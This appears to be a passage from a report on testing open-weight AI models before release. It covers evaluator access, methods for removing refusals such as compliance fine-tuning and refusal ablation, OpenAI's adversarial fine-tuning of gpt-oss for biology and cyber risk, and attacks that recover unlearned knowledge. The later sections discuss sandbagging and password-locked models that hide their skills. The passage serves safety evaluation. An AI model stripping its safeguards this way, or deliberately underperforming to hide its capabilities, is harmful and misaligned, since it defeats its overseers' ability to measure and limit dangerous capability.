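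Hosted fine-tuning keeps the weights on the developer's servers. Evaluators upload training data, the developer's system fine-tunes the model, and the evaluators test the result. OpenAI offered customers such a service for GPT-3.5 in 2023. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the provider of a commercial service can detect misuse and cut off the user. The service may also reject dangerous training data. These checks make it a poor substitute for open weights, because attackers who have the weights won't face them. Evaluators need a service with the checks turned off.

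Evaluators also need more ways to change the model than most services would offer. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says a worst-case analysis should cover changes such as pruning (removing parts of the model), merging, compression and direct edits to the weights. Casper's group describes a system that would allow more kinds of test. Evaluators would develop their tests on a mock version of the model, then submit the code to run on the real one. But Bucknall and colleagues object that the developer has to read and approve all the code.

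Evaluators can work at the developer's premises, with full access to the model in a secure room. Casper's group compares this to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 experts. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Working on site would suit large fine-tuning runs because the hardware and the engineers who know the model are nearby. But it is expensive for small evaluation groups, and the developer can observe everything they do.

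That last point matters because evaluators also have information to protect. If their test questions leak, a developer's next model may be trained on them and score well without having improved. Questions about weapons or cyberattacks may themselves be dangerous. Bucknall and colleagues add that a developer who knows the method can prepare for it, and they cite Volkswagen, whose cars detected the official emissions test and changed how their engines ran.

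They express the conflict in set notation. P is what a party wants to keep private, R is what it requires from the other party, and the subscripts M and E stand for the model's owner and the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when P<sub>M</sub> ∩ R<sub>E</sub> and P<sub>E</sub> ∩ R<sub>M</sub> are both non-empty, meaning each side needs information the other wants to withhold. Typically, the evaluator wants the weights and training details, while the owner wants to see enough of the tests to know that the evaluator is keeping to the agreement.

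Running the tests through the developer's service protects only the developer. The developer can promise not to record the questions, but evaluators may have no way to verify this. For that reason, the makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld their fully private set. Secrecy can also limit what evaluators find. After an early audit by METR's predecessor, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that such help is useful but argue that more access could provide much of the same benefit while keeping evaluators independent.

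Technical solutions are still immature. One is a secure enclave, a protected area of a chip that can run a test without either side seeing the other's data. In the demonstration that Bucknall and colleagues describe, the enclave could run only benchmarks, and the evaluators still learned the model's architecture. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a claim without revealing the data behind it, have so far protected only the model's owner. In a 2025 call for research proposals, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, wrote that verifiable audits of this kind would require significant breakthroughs. One unsolved problem it listed is how to verify tests of models that use outside tools, which would include most tests of hacking agents. Using a trusted intermediary who sees both sides' information needs no new technology, but both sides would have to agree on who that is.

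### Which objections remain when the weights will be public

The fear of theft weakens most. Once the developer publishes the weights, it no longer wants to keep them private, and Bucknall and colleagues make an explicit exception for companies with an open-weight strategy. The same applies to the model's design. Developers of closed models worry that evaluators could work out internal dimensions from token probabilities, but OpenAI listed the dimensions of gpt-oss-120b in its model card, including 36 layers and an internal width of 2,880.

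A developer can then simply send the evaluators a copy of the weights, which would alarm the owner of a closed model. The evaluators can run the model on their own machines, keep their test questions private and modify the model in any way an attacker could, and nobody has to build a special service. This removes much of the mutual privacy problem without any cryptography. At least one developer has already given outsiders early access. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of open-weight models, describes giving release candidates to three Swiss organisations: Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland for hacking, the Spiez Laboratory for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and the defence department's Cyber-Defence Campus for overall risk.

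If the evaluation can stop the release, the weights have to stay secret until the developer has decided, because a leak would make the model public whatever the decision. Evaluators therefore need security good enough for a model that might turn out to be too dangerous to publish. A developer could reduce the risk of a leak by running the first tests on site or through a hosted service, and giving evaluators the files only once those tests gave no reason to stop. Charnock and colleagues list ordinary precautions from other industries, such as accounts that expire, access only to what each person needs, and records of who opened which file.

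Some material stays sensitive after release, and some becomes more sensitive. A maliciously fine-tuned version is more dangerous than the public model, and so are the data and settings used to produce it. A leaked fine-tuning recipe would keep working on every copy of an open-weight model. Confidentiality agreements and redacted transcripts are easy to justify for this kind of information, but harder to justify for the score at which a developer would have withheld the model, because an attacker would learn very little from it.

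Publishing the weights doesn't reveal the training data and methods, so these remain commercial secrets. The taxonomy offers a partial answer, because a developer can give full access to the model while disclosing less about how it was made. The developer might tell evaluators what share of the data covered topics with both harmful and harmless uses, and how much of it got past the filters, without handing over the data itself.

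Giving evaluators early access to the weights lowers some costs. The developer doesn't have to build a secure interface, and evaluators can run a model like gpt-oss-120b on a single large chip, although fine-tuning takes more hardware. Someone still has to pay for that hardware and for staff to answer questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest naming one contact for evaluators and using standard terms, so that each evaluation doesn't begin with a new negotiation. Small developers may still struggle to afford this, and evaluators still need funding for their own wages.

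Delay hurts any developer, but developers have more reason to accept it when a release can't be undone. As the MAIAM paper notes, no mechanism ensures that anyone evaluates modified versions of an open-weight model before people use them. Four more weeks of testing before release may give the developer its last chance to act on what the tests find.

A long evaluation can also become outdated if the developer keeps changing the model, which Charnock and colleagues raise as a drawback of the 20-day period. Users of a closed service usually can't check whether the evaluators tested the version they are using, but people who download open weights can if the evaluators publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the exact contents of the files. If the downloaded files produce a different code, the developer has published something other than what the evaluators tested.

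## Testing with refusals removed

Evaluators who have the weights or a helpful-only version should deal with refusals before they test anything else. Benchmarks usually score a refusal as a wrong answer, so a low score may reflect either refusals or a lack of ability, which makes every later test harder to interpret. If evaluators give the model a web browser and the score stays at zero, the browser may not help or the model may still be refusing. If they train the model on biology and the score jumps, the model may have learned some biology or only become more willing to answer.

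Refusal rates vary enough to hide large differences in knowledge. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of dangerous and harmless biology questions, reports that 52 leading models differed by more than 90 percentage points in the share of dangerous questions they answered. A single model's refusal rate can also change from one test to the next. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives gpt-oss-120b a refusal score of 61.3% on the dangerous BioTIER questions, yet Wallace and colleagues found that the model always refused OpenAI's long-form questions on biological threats and never refused the hacking exercises. Evaluators therefore need to measure refusals on the same questions they use to measure capability. For gpt-oss, removing refusals made a large difference in biology but brought no meaningful benefit in cybersecurity.

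### Pre-mitigation and post-mitigation testing

Many safety reports use the terms "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation". Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, define a pre-mitigation model as one that has no safety measures and refuses nothing. A post-mitigation model has safety training, filters around it, or both. For an open-weight release, these are roughly the helpful-only version and the released model. The developer may not have an earlier copy that refuses nothing, despite what the name "pre-mitigation" suggests, because companies often train a model to refuse and to do other things at the same time. They then have to make a helpful-only version separately.

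Bowen and colleagues argue that companies should report both results, and they explain what each combination would mean. Their conclusions depend on whether the model is offered through a company's service or has public weights.

| Dangerous capability before safeguards | Refusals after safeguards | Offering the model as a service | Publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None found | Strong | Probably safe | Probably safe |
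| None found | Weak | May be safe, but later models need better safeguards | May be safe, with the same warning |
| Found | Strong | May be safe with restrictions | Unsafe |
| Found | Weak | Unsafe without stronger safeguards | Unsafe |

Whether a model's weights can be safely published depends only on its capabilities, because users can remove its refusals. Strong refusals can justify offering a dangerous model as a service, but they can't justify publishing its weights.

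The developer of an open-weight model still has a reason to test the released version with its refusals intact. Bowen and colleagues, answering the objection that one convincing argument for safety is enough, argue that refusal tests also show whether a company's safety training will be good enough for its next, more capable model. But this doesn't give the tests any weight in the decision to publish the current model.

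Bowen and colleagues tried their scheme on four closed models. Without access to helpful-only versions, they estimated the models' knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions harmless enough that the models almost never refused. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o got 70 to 75% right, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. With a limit of 80%, all four pass. With a limit of 60%, only Claude and Gemini pass, and the researchers suggest that these two may be safe even with open weights. That seems too generous, since nobody had fine-tuned the models or given them tools for the test. The researchers say that the numbers aren't definitive and that evaluation results should count as lower bounds.

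Harmless stand-in questions like these are the easiest way around refusals, because the evaluator doesn't have to change the model. But they can't measure how well the model would answer a request that is openly about a weapon.

### Three ways to get a compliant model

The simplest option for outside evaluators is to get a helpful-only version from the developer, who does the work and usually has the best tools for it. OpenAI made its version of gpt-oss by adding a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded compliant answers to unsafe requests, as it had done for ChatGPT agent, a closed system. Wallace and colleagues report that the refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, and that with mild tuning the model could keep its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a graduate-level science test.

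A helpful-only version is a security risk, because a thief could misuse it without further work. Evaluators also have to check that the version they receive matches its label. Bowen and colleagues point out that Meta described some of its 2024 cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails", although the models still refused some requests. Anthropic used a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models without saying how often that version refused.

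Evaluators who have the weights can fine-tune the model to comply themselves, by training it on requests paired with compliant answers. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation FAR.AI did this with a few dozen examples. Their free software can fine-tune models of up to about 300 billion weights on one machine with eight H100 chips. The main drawback is that a small, hurried round of training can make the model's answers worse.

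Fine-tuning can also remove refusals by accident. The toolkit includes harmless training data to simulate a company adapting a model to its own needs, unintentionally weakening the safeguards, and publishing the result.

The third method, refusal ablation, involves no training. When a model is about to refuse, its activations differ in a fairly consistent way from its activations on harmless requests. Researchers can represent this difference as a direction in the space of possible activations and edit the weights to suppress that direction. The "abliterated" models on Hugging Face get their name from this technique. Ablation needs less compute than fine-tuning, but someone has to adapt the software to each new model design.

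### What the Safety Gap Toolkit measured

Dombrowski and colleagues used the toolkit to compare released models with versions whose refusals they had removed. They tested five Llama-3 models from Meta, with 1 billion to 405 billion weights, and five Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion.

They wanted to measure a model's "effective dangerous capabilities", meaning its capacity to give accurate, usable instructions in response to harmful requests. The direct way would be to ask realistic questions about weapons and compare the answers with those of experts. They knew of no such benchmark, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. So they estimated the quantity from two separate measurements:

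effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 mostly harmless multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The compliance rate is the share of questions the model answers from a new set of 1,111 openly dangerous ones. A second AI model judges whether each response complied. The safety gap is the increase in effective dangerous capability when safeguards are removed.

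The toolkit compares the probabilities that the model assigns to A, B, C and D as the first token of its response, and counts the most probable letter as the answer, so that it can score accuracy even on questions the model would have refused.

On the biology questions, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards made little difference. Most of the released models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology questions, while the modified versions complied with up to 95%.

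Those round figures show why the gap grew with size. At 5% compliance, the smallest model has an effective dangerous capability of 0.03 and the largest 0.04. At 95%, the values are 0.52 and 0.81. The released models look about equally harmless because their low compliance hides almost all of the difference in knowledge. An evaluator who tested only those versions would have seen almost no increase in danger between the smallest model and one hundreds of times larger. The Qwen2.5 models followed the same pattern.

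Llama-3.3-70B was an exception because it complied with many more dangerous requests as released. Weak safeguards like these narrow the gap between results before and after refusals are removed, without making the model any safer. A developer deciding whether to publish weights should therefore look mainly at the result after removal. The gap is more useful for judging how much the safety training had been hiding.

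Under this formula, a model that knew nothing could score 0.24 at 95% compliance, because it could get a quarter of the four-option questions right by guessing. Without the points for guessing, the largest Llama model would be about twice as accurate as the smallest, rather than one and a half times. By multiplying compliance by accuracy, Dombrowski and colleagues also assume that a model answers dangerous questions as accurately as harmless ones, and they accept that they may have overestimated the danger if it doesn't. They studied only two model families, neither of which had safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning.

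The researchers tested answer quality by asking each model 100 harmless trivia questions that required written answers and having Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, judge the responses. The fine-tuned versions typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points below the originals, with smaller losses in larger models. After refusal ablation, the answers were about as good as before. The researchers' hardware couldn't run ablation on the 405-billion-weight model, so this finding doesn't cover it.

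The quality also dropped after fine-tuning on harmless data, so the harmful content of the examples was probably not the main cause. The multiple-choice scores did not clearly show the damage, which is a reason for some caution about OpenAI's check on gpt-oss, because GPQA is also a multiple-choice test.

The study used Llama and Qwen models from 2024, and newer open-weight models contain considerably more knowledge. If the pattern holds for them, their refusals hide more knowledge than those of the 2024 models did. OpenAI's tests of its 2025 model gpt-oss are a more recent example.

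### gpt-oss on the Gryphon Free Response test

Gryphon Free Response is the set of biological threat questions on which the released gpt-oss scored 0.0. OpenAI wrote it with Gryphon Scientific, a company with experience with dangerous biological agents in national security work. The questions cover five stages of creating a biological threat, from idea to release. OpenAI graded the answers against detailed criteria using a version of its o1-preview model without safety measures, which avoids the risk that the grader will refuse to assess a dangerous answer. Human experts score about 20%.

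Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss at several stages of modification, so it is possible to see where the increase came from.

| Version of gpt-oss-120b | Score (%) | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.0 | – |
| Refusals removed | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Refusals removed, with browsing | 66.9 | 4.4 |
| Refusals removed, with browsing and biology training | 71.5 | 4.6 |

Removing the model's refusals was enough to bring it to about 87% of its final score, which was three times the expert score. Browsing and the training meant to add skill contributed the other 9 points. The released model already had most of the knowledge, but an evaluator who had only the first and last rows might have concluded that the knowledge came from OpenAI's biology training.

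The split is approximate because training a model to comply could also slightly improve or weaken its biology skills, and some of OpenAI's tests have margins of error several points wide. The last two increases could be somewhat larger or smaller than they look, though an error of that size would hardly affect the first.

After the same modification, the score on ProtocolQA, which tests troubleshooting of laboratory procedures, fell from 26.5% to 22.5%. The released model seldom refused these questions, so removing refusals could do little to raise the score. The test has 108 questions, so the fall amounts to about four questions. It could easily be due to chance, but it could also reflect slight damage from the extra training.

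OpenAI used jailbreak prompts and discarded refusals when it tested rival open-weight models for comparison, instead of modifying the models to remove refusals. This takes much less work, but awkward prompts may make the answers worse. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated the rival models' worst-case capabilities, partly because they didn't fine-tune them. To compare two open-weight models fairly, evaluators should use the same removal method on both, or at least report which method they used on each.

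### Checking that the removal worked

Evaluators should report refusal rates on the same questions before and after refusals are removed. METR had asked OpenAI for these figures, and considered the request at least partly met when OpenAI published graphs for the version with refusals removed and explained how it had trained that version. But the graphs show scores, and readers can't tell from a score of 62.5% whether the missing points come from refusals or mistakes. With a refusal rate near zero, they are probably mostly mistakes, but a count of refusals on each test would show whether that is true.

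The number of refusals depends on how evaluators define one. *Beam Model Technical Report* counts answers that replace the requested information with general background or safer alternatives. This is a better rule than searching for phrases like "I can't help with that", because such a search would treat a lecture on laboratory safety as a compliant answer. The report also counts empty responses as refusals. In a capability test, it would be better to list those separately, since a software fault could cause them.

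Evaluators could check whether they have removed a model's refusals by giving it a small set of requests that almost any safe model should refuse. *RefusalBench* (2026) describes a set of 15, each of which has an explicit harmful aim, asks for usable instructions and has no medical or defensive purpose. The study put each request to 19 models five times. A well-behaved model should refuse at least 95% of the requests, while a version with its refusals removed should answer nearly all of them. If it doesn't, evaluators need to repeat the removal or try another method before they trust any low capability score.

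Evaluators also need to check whether removing refusals has damaged the model's general ability. Given what happened to the fine-tuned Llama models, this retest should include written answers as well as multiple-choice questions. It should also include harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous tests, for example by requiring a long plan or the use of a terminal if those tests do. If the modified model does noticeably worse than the original, its scores on the dangerous tests are probably too low, and a gentler round of training or refusal ablation may give a better estimate.

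Some problems only show up when people read the transcripts. A model may no longer refuse but still give vague answers or leave out the one step that matters. An automated grader might give such an answer partial credit and record the flaw as a lack of knowledge. Training for compliance could encourage these answers if it rewards sounding willing without checking that the answers are correct. *BioTIER* lists examining the content of models' responses more closely as an immediate next step, because counting substantive answers doesn't measure their quality.

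Deliberately weak answers are harder to detect, since a model that holds back can look like one that doesn't know. One possible check is to pair each dangerous question with a harmless one that needs similar knowledge. If the model does well on the harmless questions and badly on the dangerous ones, something may still be suppressing its answers. The two questions in each pair have to be equally difficult, so specialists need to write them. Specialists also need to read at least a sample of the transcripts. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) applies a related idea to AI agents that do biosecurity work by scoring their technical competence and refusals separately.

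### Why the result is a floor

A model's score with refusals removed is a minimum for what a determined user could get from it, because the user can also add tools, make more attempts and train the model further. The true figure would be higher still if the evaluators missed some refusals or their method damaged the model. Thinking Machines tested helpful-only versions of its Inkling models, so its results were closer to the bottom of the range of possible misuse than to the top, unless it also made a serious effort to raise the models' capabilities.

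On each test, the model's capability is at least the higher of its scores before and after refusals are removed, because someone who downloads the model can keep both versions and use whichever answers a question better. For gpt-oss, the higher scores are 62.5% on Gryphon Free Response, from the modified version, and 26.5% on ProtocolQA, from the released version.

A model's score with refusals removed is a floor for what it can score on the test, but people may be able to do less harm in practice than that score suggests. A model can write a good answer about a pathogen for a user who has neither a laboratory nor the skill to follow the instructions.

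If the model stays below the developer's threshold at this stage, the developer still doesn't know how far additional training could raise it.

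## Fine-tuning the model to find its ceiling

Evaluators have to train a model themselves to learn how far training could raise its dangerous capabilities. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had published results from adversarial fine-tuning done before release. They also found no standard procedure for it. OpenAI's study is therefore the main worked example. Other researchers have tested the method by fine-tuning models whose abilities they already knew and checking whether the training brought those abilities out.

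### Choosing a skill and gathering data

Evaluators first have to decide which skill to improve. If a model would need several skills to cross the threshold, they should start with the one furthest below it. For example, if a model writes excellent plans but can't help a novice when an experiment fails, more training in planning wouldn't solve the novice's problem. In OpenAI's first experiments, the biology skill furthest below the expert baseline was finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the team built a dataset specifically for it. If one skill alone would be enough to cross the threshold, evaluators should start with the skill closest to it.

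The training data should come from the same field as the test. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which the contents of the data strongly affected how well an attack worked, so evaluators should try several data mixtures before concluding that a model can't improve.

Evaluators then divide their questions into three sets. The model trains on the first. The evaluators use the second, the validation set, to compare settings and decide when to stop training, and they keep the third, the test set, for the final score. They need the third set because the version with the highest validation score probably got there partly by chance. Suppose they compare 20 equally good versions, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the highest score will be more than 5 points too high. Testing the chosen version on new questions removes this upward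 bias.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that test questions resembling the training data can also inflate a score. A model with a browser may find the answers online. Either kind of leak makes a high score hard to interpret, but a score that stays below the threshold despite a leak is still reassuring.

Separating the sets too thoroughly causes the opposite error. An attacker who wants help with one task can train the model on examples of that task, so evaluators who train only on other tasks may miss what the attacker would find. The three sets should therefore contain different questions about the same skill.

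### Supervised or reinforcement learning

In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains to reproduce correct answers that people or other models have written. Reinforcement learning needs no written answers, but it needs a way to score the model's own attempts, and some of those attempts have to succeed. If a model succeeds in a share p of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

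1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

With 64 attempts, a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 96% chance of producing at least one success to reward. If it succeeds 0.1% of the time, the chance drops to 6%, so it learns nothing from most of the training.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) deliberately hid skills in models, then used reinforcement learning to recover them. This restored most of the performance in programming but worked less well in mathematics, where the model's starting answers were so poor that it rarely came across a good solution. When many of the written answers used for supervised fine-tuning were wrong, the model ended up with a lower score, however many answers it trained on.

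Greenblatt and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on answers of middling quality, combined with reinforcement learning, often reached a high score in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone. This is useful for testing dangerous capabilities, since evaluators may not be able to get many expert answers.

### Reading the learning curve and deciding when to stop

A learning curve plots the validation score against the amount of training. Evaluators should choose a stopping rule before they begin. They might stop as soon as the model crosses the threshold, or when several separate runs have each gone a set number of checks without the validation score improving by more than its margin of error. If the money runs out while the curve is still rising, evaluators should report the last score as a minimum estimate of the model's capability.

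Evaluators also need to track the model's general ability during fine-tuning, as they do when they remove refusals. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) defines the attacker's goal as a model that complies with harmful requests and keeps its general capability, and it measures compliance and capability separately. If the model's score on the dangerous-capability test falls along with its general ability, the evaluators have probably trained it for too long, and an earlier version will give a better estimate of its ceiling.

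A flat curve shows that more of the same training no longer helps on this test. The model may have reached its limit, but the curve could also be flat for several other reasons.

| Possible cause of a flat curve | How to check |
|---|---|
| The model almost never succeeds, so there is nothing to reward | Count the successes during training, then add easier tasks or written answers |
| The data don't cover the missing skill | Ask specialists to compare the model's mistakes with the training examples |
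| The training settings don't suit the model | Repeat the training with other settings |
| The model is memorising its training questions | Compare its training score with its validation score |
| The test is too easy or too hard to register progress | Add tasks of intermediate difficulty or give partial credit |
| Something other than the trained skill is holding the model back | Read transcripts of failed attempts |

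A single fine-tuning run can be misleading. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) told the open-weight model Qwen3-32B to answer questions wrongly, then tried to undo this by fine-tuning it. Its accuracy on school science questions averaged 77% over five runs, with a reported spread of 32 points either way, so an evaluator who had trained the model only once could have got a very different figure.

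The case for a real ceiling is stronger if evaluators have ruled out the causes in the table and scores level off at about the same point with several methods. Even then, the evidence applies only to the methods and data they tried.

### OpenAI's biology training

Wallace and colleagues ran further reinforcement learning on a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b. During each attempt, the model could alternate between reasoning and browsing the web. It could already browse, but the team trained it to browse better because OpenAI had found earlier that browsing substantially improved biology scores.

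The training data combined five kinds of material:

- published sets of biology and chemistry questions
- internal OpenAI datasets, including one on tacit knowledge (practical know-how that people rarely write down) made with Gryphon Scientific
- laboratory protocols into which OpenAI's o3 model had introduced errors for gpt-oss to find
- browsing tasks from the training of Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes reports
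- the data used to remove refusals

The published sets included the biology questions from GPQA, so the team could no longer use them to check whether the training had damaged the model. Wallace and colleagues don't describe a separate validation set for biology. If they chose the final version partly by its test scores, those scores may be slightly too high.

OpenAI ran four tests of its own and compared the fine-tuned model with the closed model o3 and three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking). It used a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests, to represent an attacker who gets around refusals.

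| Test | What it measures | Human score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published protocols, with short written answers | 54% (80th-percentile expert) | Below o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% (experts) | Below o3, no clear difference from the three open-weight models |
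| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | Multiple-choice questions that may depend on knowing people in the field | 80% (the experts' most common answer) | One point above o3, about level with Kimi K2 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in protocols that aren't online | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | Below o3, clearly above the three open-weight models |

The fine-tuned model far exceeded the experts on Gryphon Free Response but still couldn't match them at debugging protocols, even though the team had built training data for that purpose. This is the most informative biology result in the study because it concerns the skill that was holding the model back. The model may not have reached its limit, though, because the errors o3 generated for that data may have been a poor substitute for real laboratory mistakes.

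TroubleshootingBench addresses the problem of leaked answers. Biologists with PhDs wrote up protocols they had carried out themselves and that were not available online. For each protocol, they described the result of doing a step wrong and asked what the mistake was. The questions focus on physical details, such as how to break up a tissue sample. Twelve other experts answered one question on each of the 52 protocols, and the models answered the same 52 questions. With 52 questions, the 95% margin of error is roughly 13 points either way for a model that scores about 36% and answers each question once.

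SecureBio supplied four more tests. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers the knowledge needed to work with particular pathogens, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers common laboratory methods, and the Virology Capabilities Test covers problems in virology experiments. World-Class Biology has 70 questions that only a few specialists could answer. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to include. Human experts average 22% on the original virology test, but their score isn't directly comparable with that of gpt-oss, which can't read images and took a text-only version.

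The comparisons with other open-weight models favour gpt-oss because OpenAI didn't fine-tune those models or give them the same tools. Wallace and colleagues note that if another model scores higher despite this, it is probably more capable. A narrow win for gpt-oss is much weaker evidence that gpt-oss is more capable. In a fairer comparison, using the released gpt-oss without browsing, they found that another open-weight model already scored as well or nearly as well on most of the biology tests.

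These comparison models all date from 2025, and open-weight models have improved since. A developer who repeats the study needs to compare its model with current ones, because the old results can't show how much a new release would add.

The team also tried majority voting, in which several copies of the model answer a multiple-choice question independently and the most common answer counts. This did not improve the model's score on the Tacit Knowledge test. Voting corrects occasional mistakes but makes consistent ones more frequent. If a model picks the right answer to a question 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, a large vote will almost always be wrong.

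### OpenAI's cybersecurity training

For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues separated their data more clearly. They trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, some from high-school and college competitions and others with no difficulty rating. They used Cybench to decide when to stop training, after removing challenges that overlapped with their other sets. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

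The model worked in a terminal with standard security software and could browse the web. Many solutions to old competition challenges are online, so the team used o3 to list the sites that carried them and blocked those sites. The team also blocked any page that contained a challenge's hidden text, or its name unless that name was a common security term. The team saw no cases of the model cheating through the browser.

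The final tests also included five cyber ranges, simulated networks where the model has to carry out a series of steps. OpenAI rated four as easy and one as medium. In the medium one, the model has to move between several of an online shop's machines and exploit a different weakness at each stage. Real company networks are more complex than any of the five. OpenAI had no human scores for its cybersecurity tests, but it expected a professional to solve all five ranges and most of the challenges.

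Training appeared to raise the score on the professional challenges slightly, but the increase was within the margin of error. No version of gpt-oss did better than o3 on any of the tests. On the cyber ranges, every model scored 0% unless it received hints.

None of these models could complete even an easy network attack unaided, so they all scored zero. These scores don't reveal whether training helped, because a model that got one step further than before would still score zero. Counting completed steps would measure that progress and give some warning of how close a later model was to succeeding.

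Transcripts helped explain the flat result. The model lost time on slow commands, made errors with its tools, gave up on promising approaches too early and sometimes guessed. These are general weaknesses in carrying out long tasks. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on such tasks, so Wallace and colleagues weren't surprised that hacking practice added little. Browsing didn't help much either. The fine-tuned model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases and found something useful in only 4%.

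The training data may also have played a part. The model was trained on easier challenges than those in the final test, whereas an attacker could also train it on professional ones. The result shows that skill gained on easier challenges carried over poorly, but it is weaker evidence of what training on harder ones would achieve.

The researchers tried three other approaches. They fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful solutions by a forerunner of o3, and they had the model propose several next steps and choose among them. Neither raised scores by more than four points. They also estimated what repeated attempts would achieve by fitting a curve to the share of challenges the model solved at least once in k attempts:

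share solved = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k<sup>α</sup></sup>

Here p is the chance of success in one attempt. The exponent α accounts for a model's tendency to fail in the same way each time. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, and a lower value means that extra attempts help less. Extrapolating the curve suggests that solving 75% of the professional challenges would take 367 attempts at each, an estimate the researchers describe as naive.

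Wallace and colleagues list several ways they may have missed the model's ceiling. Besides the limits of their data, they used simple scaffolding, although other researchers had obtained better results by dividing the work among several agents. They didn't combine the model with other models. Most of their tests cover only single steps in a longer process. They also used test scores as the only measure of how much a model adds to risk, though how easily it can be fine-tuned and how often it invents facts could matter too.

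### What fine-tuning predicts about attacks nobody has tried

Evaluators can't test attacks that don't exist yet. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) investigated whether fine-tuning can show roughly how well such attacks would work. They used eight unlearning methods, which are meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model, to suppress potentially dangerous biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model. They saved eight versions from each method and added one that other researchers had published, for a total of 65 models.

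The researchers attacked every version in 11 ways. Five attacks searched for inputs that would bring the knowledge back, and six tampered with the weights or activations. The input attacks stood in for methods that an evaluator hadn't foreseen. Two of the tampering attacks fine-tuned the model on biology papers, and the better of these did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 versions. The UK AI Security Institute then ran an attack that most of the researchers had no access to. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65.

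The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions for the original model and for the best version from five of the methods. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Version | Before attack (%) | After the best input attack (%) | After the best tampering attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24 | 38 | 71 |
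| PullBack & proJect | 31 | 32 | 64 |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28 | 29 | 36 |

An evaluator who only prompted the model after representation rerouting would have concluded that it knew almost nothing about the subject, but fine-tuning restored nearly all of its knowledge within 16 training steps. Tamper Attack Resistance withstood fine-tuning best, but it damaged the model so badly that the model often struggled to write fluently.

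Che and colleagues also found that some milder tampering helps predict how vulnerable a model is. Pruning and fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text recovered less knowledge, but they tended to work better on models where input attacks also worked better. Three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation between all the attacks. Evaluators may therefore be able to learn most of what they need from a few different attacks, without running every known one.

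The first row of the table shows the original model, which isn't one of the 65. The best input attack on it reached 75%, and the best tampering attack only 71%. Most models that developers consider releasing haven't gone through unlearning and are more like the original, so evaluators should still try better prompts after fine-tuning. The experiments cover only one small model and knowledge it once had. They show that fine-tuning is good at bringing back suppressed knowledge, but they don't test whether it can estimate how much new skill an attacker could add.

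### Whether fine-tuning recovers hidden capabilities

A model can have a capability that no prompt known to the evaluators brings out. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes several ways this could happen. Unlearning may suppress a skill without removing it. Training a model not to refuse may stop its open refusals but leave it giving poor answers. A malicious developer could hide a skill, and a future model might underperform strategically.

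Evaluators normally don't know what hidden skills a model has, so they can't tell whether they have found them all. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem in 2024 by hiding skills themselves. They trained a model to answer as well as it could when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden skills without the password and compared the result with the model's performance when the prompt included it.

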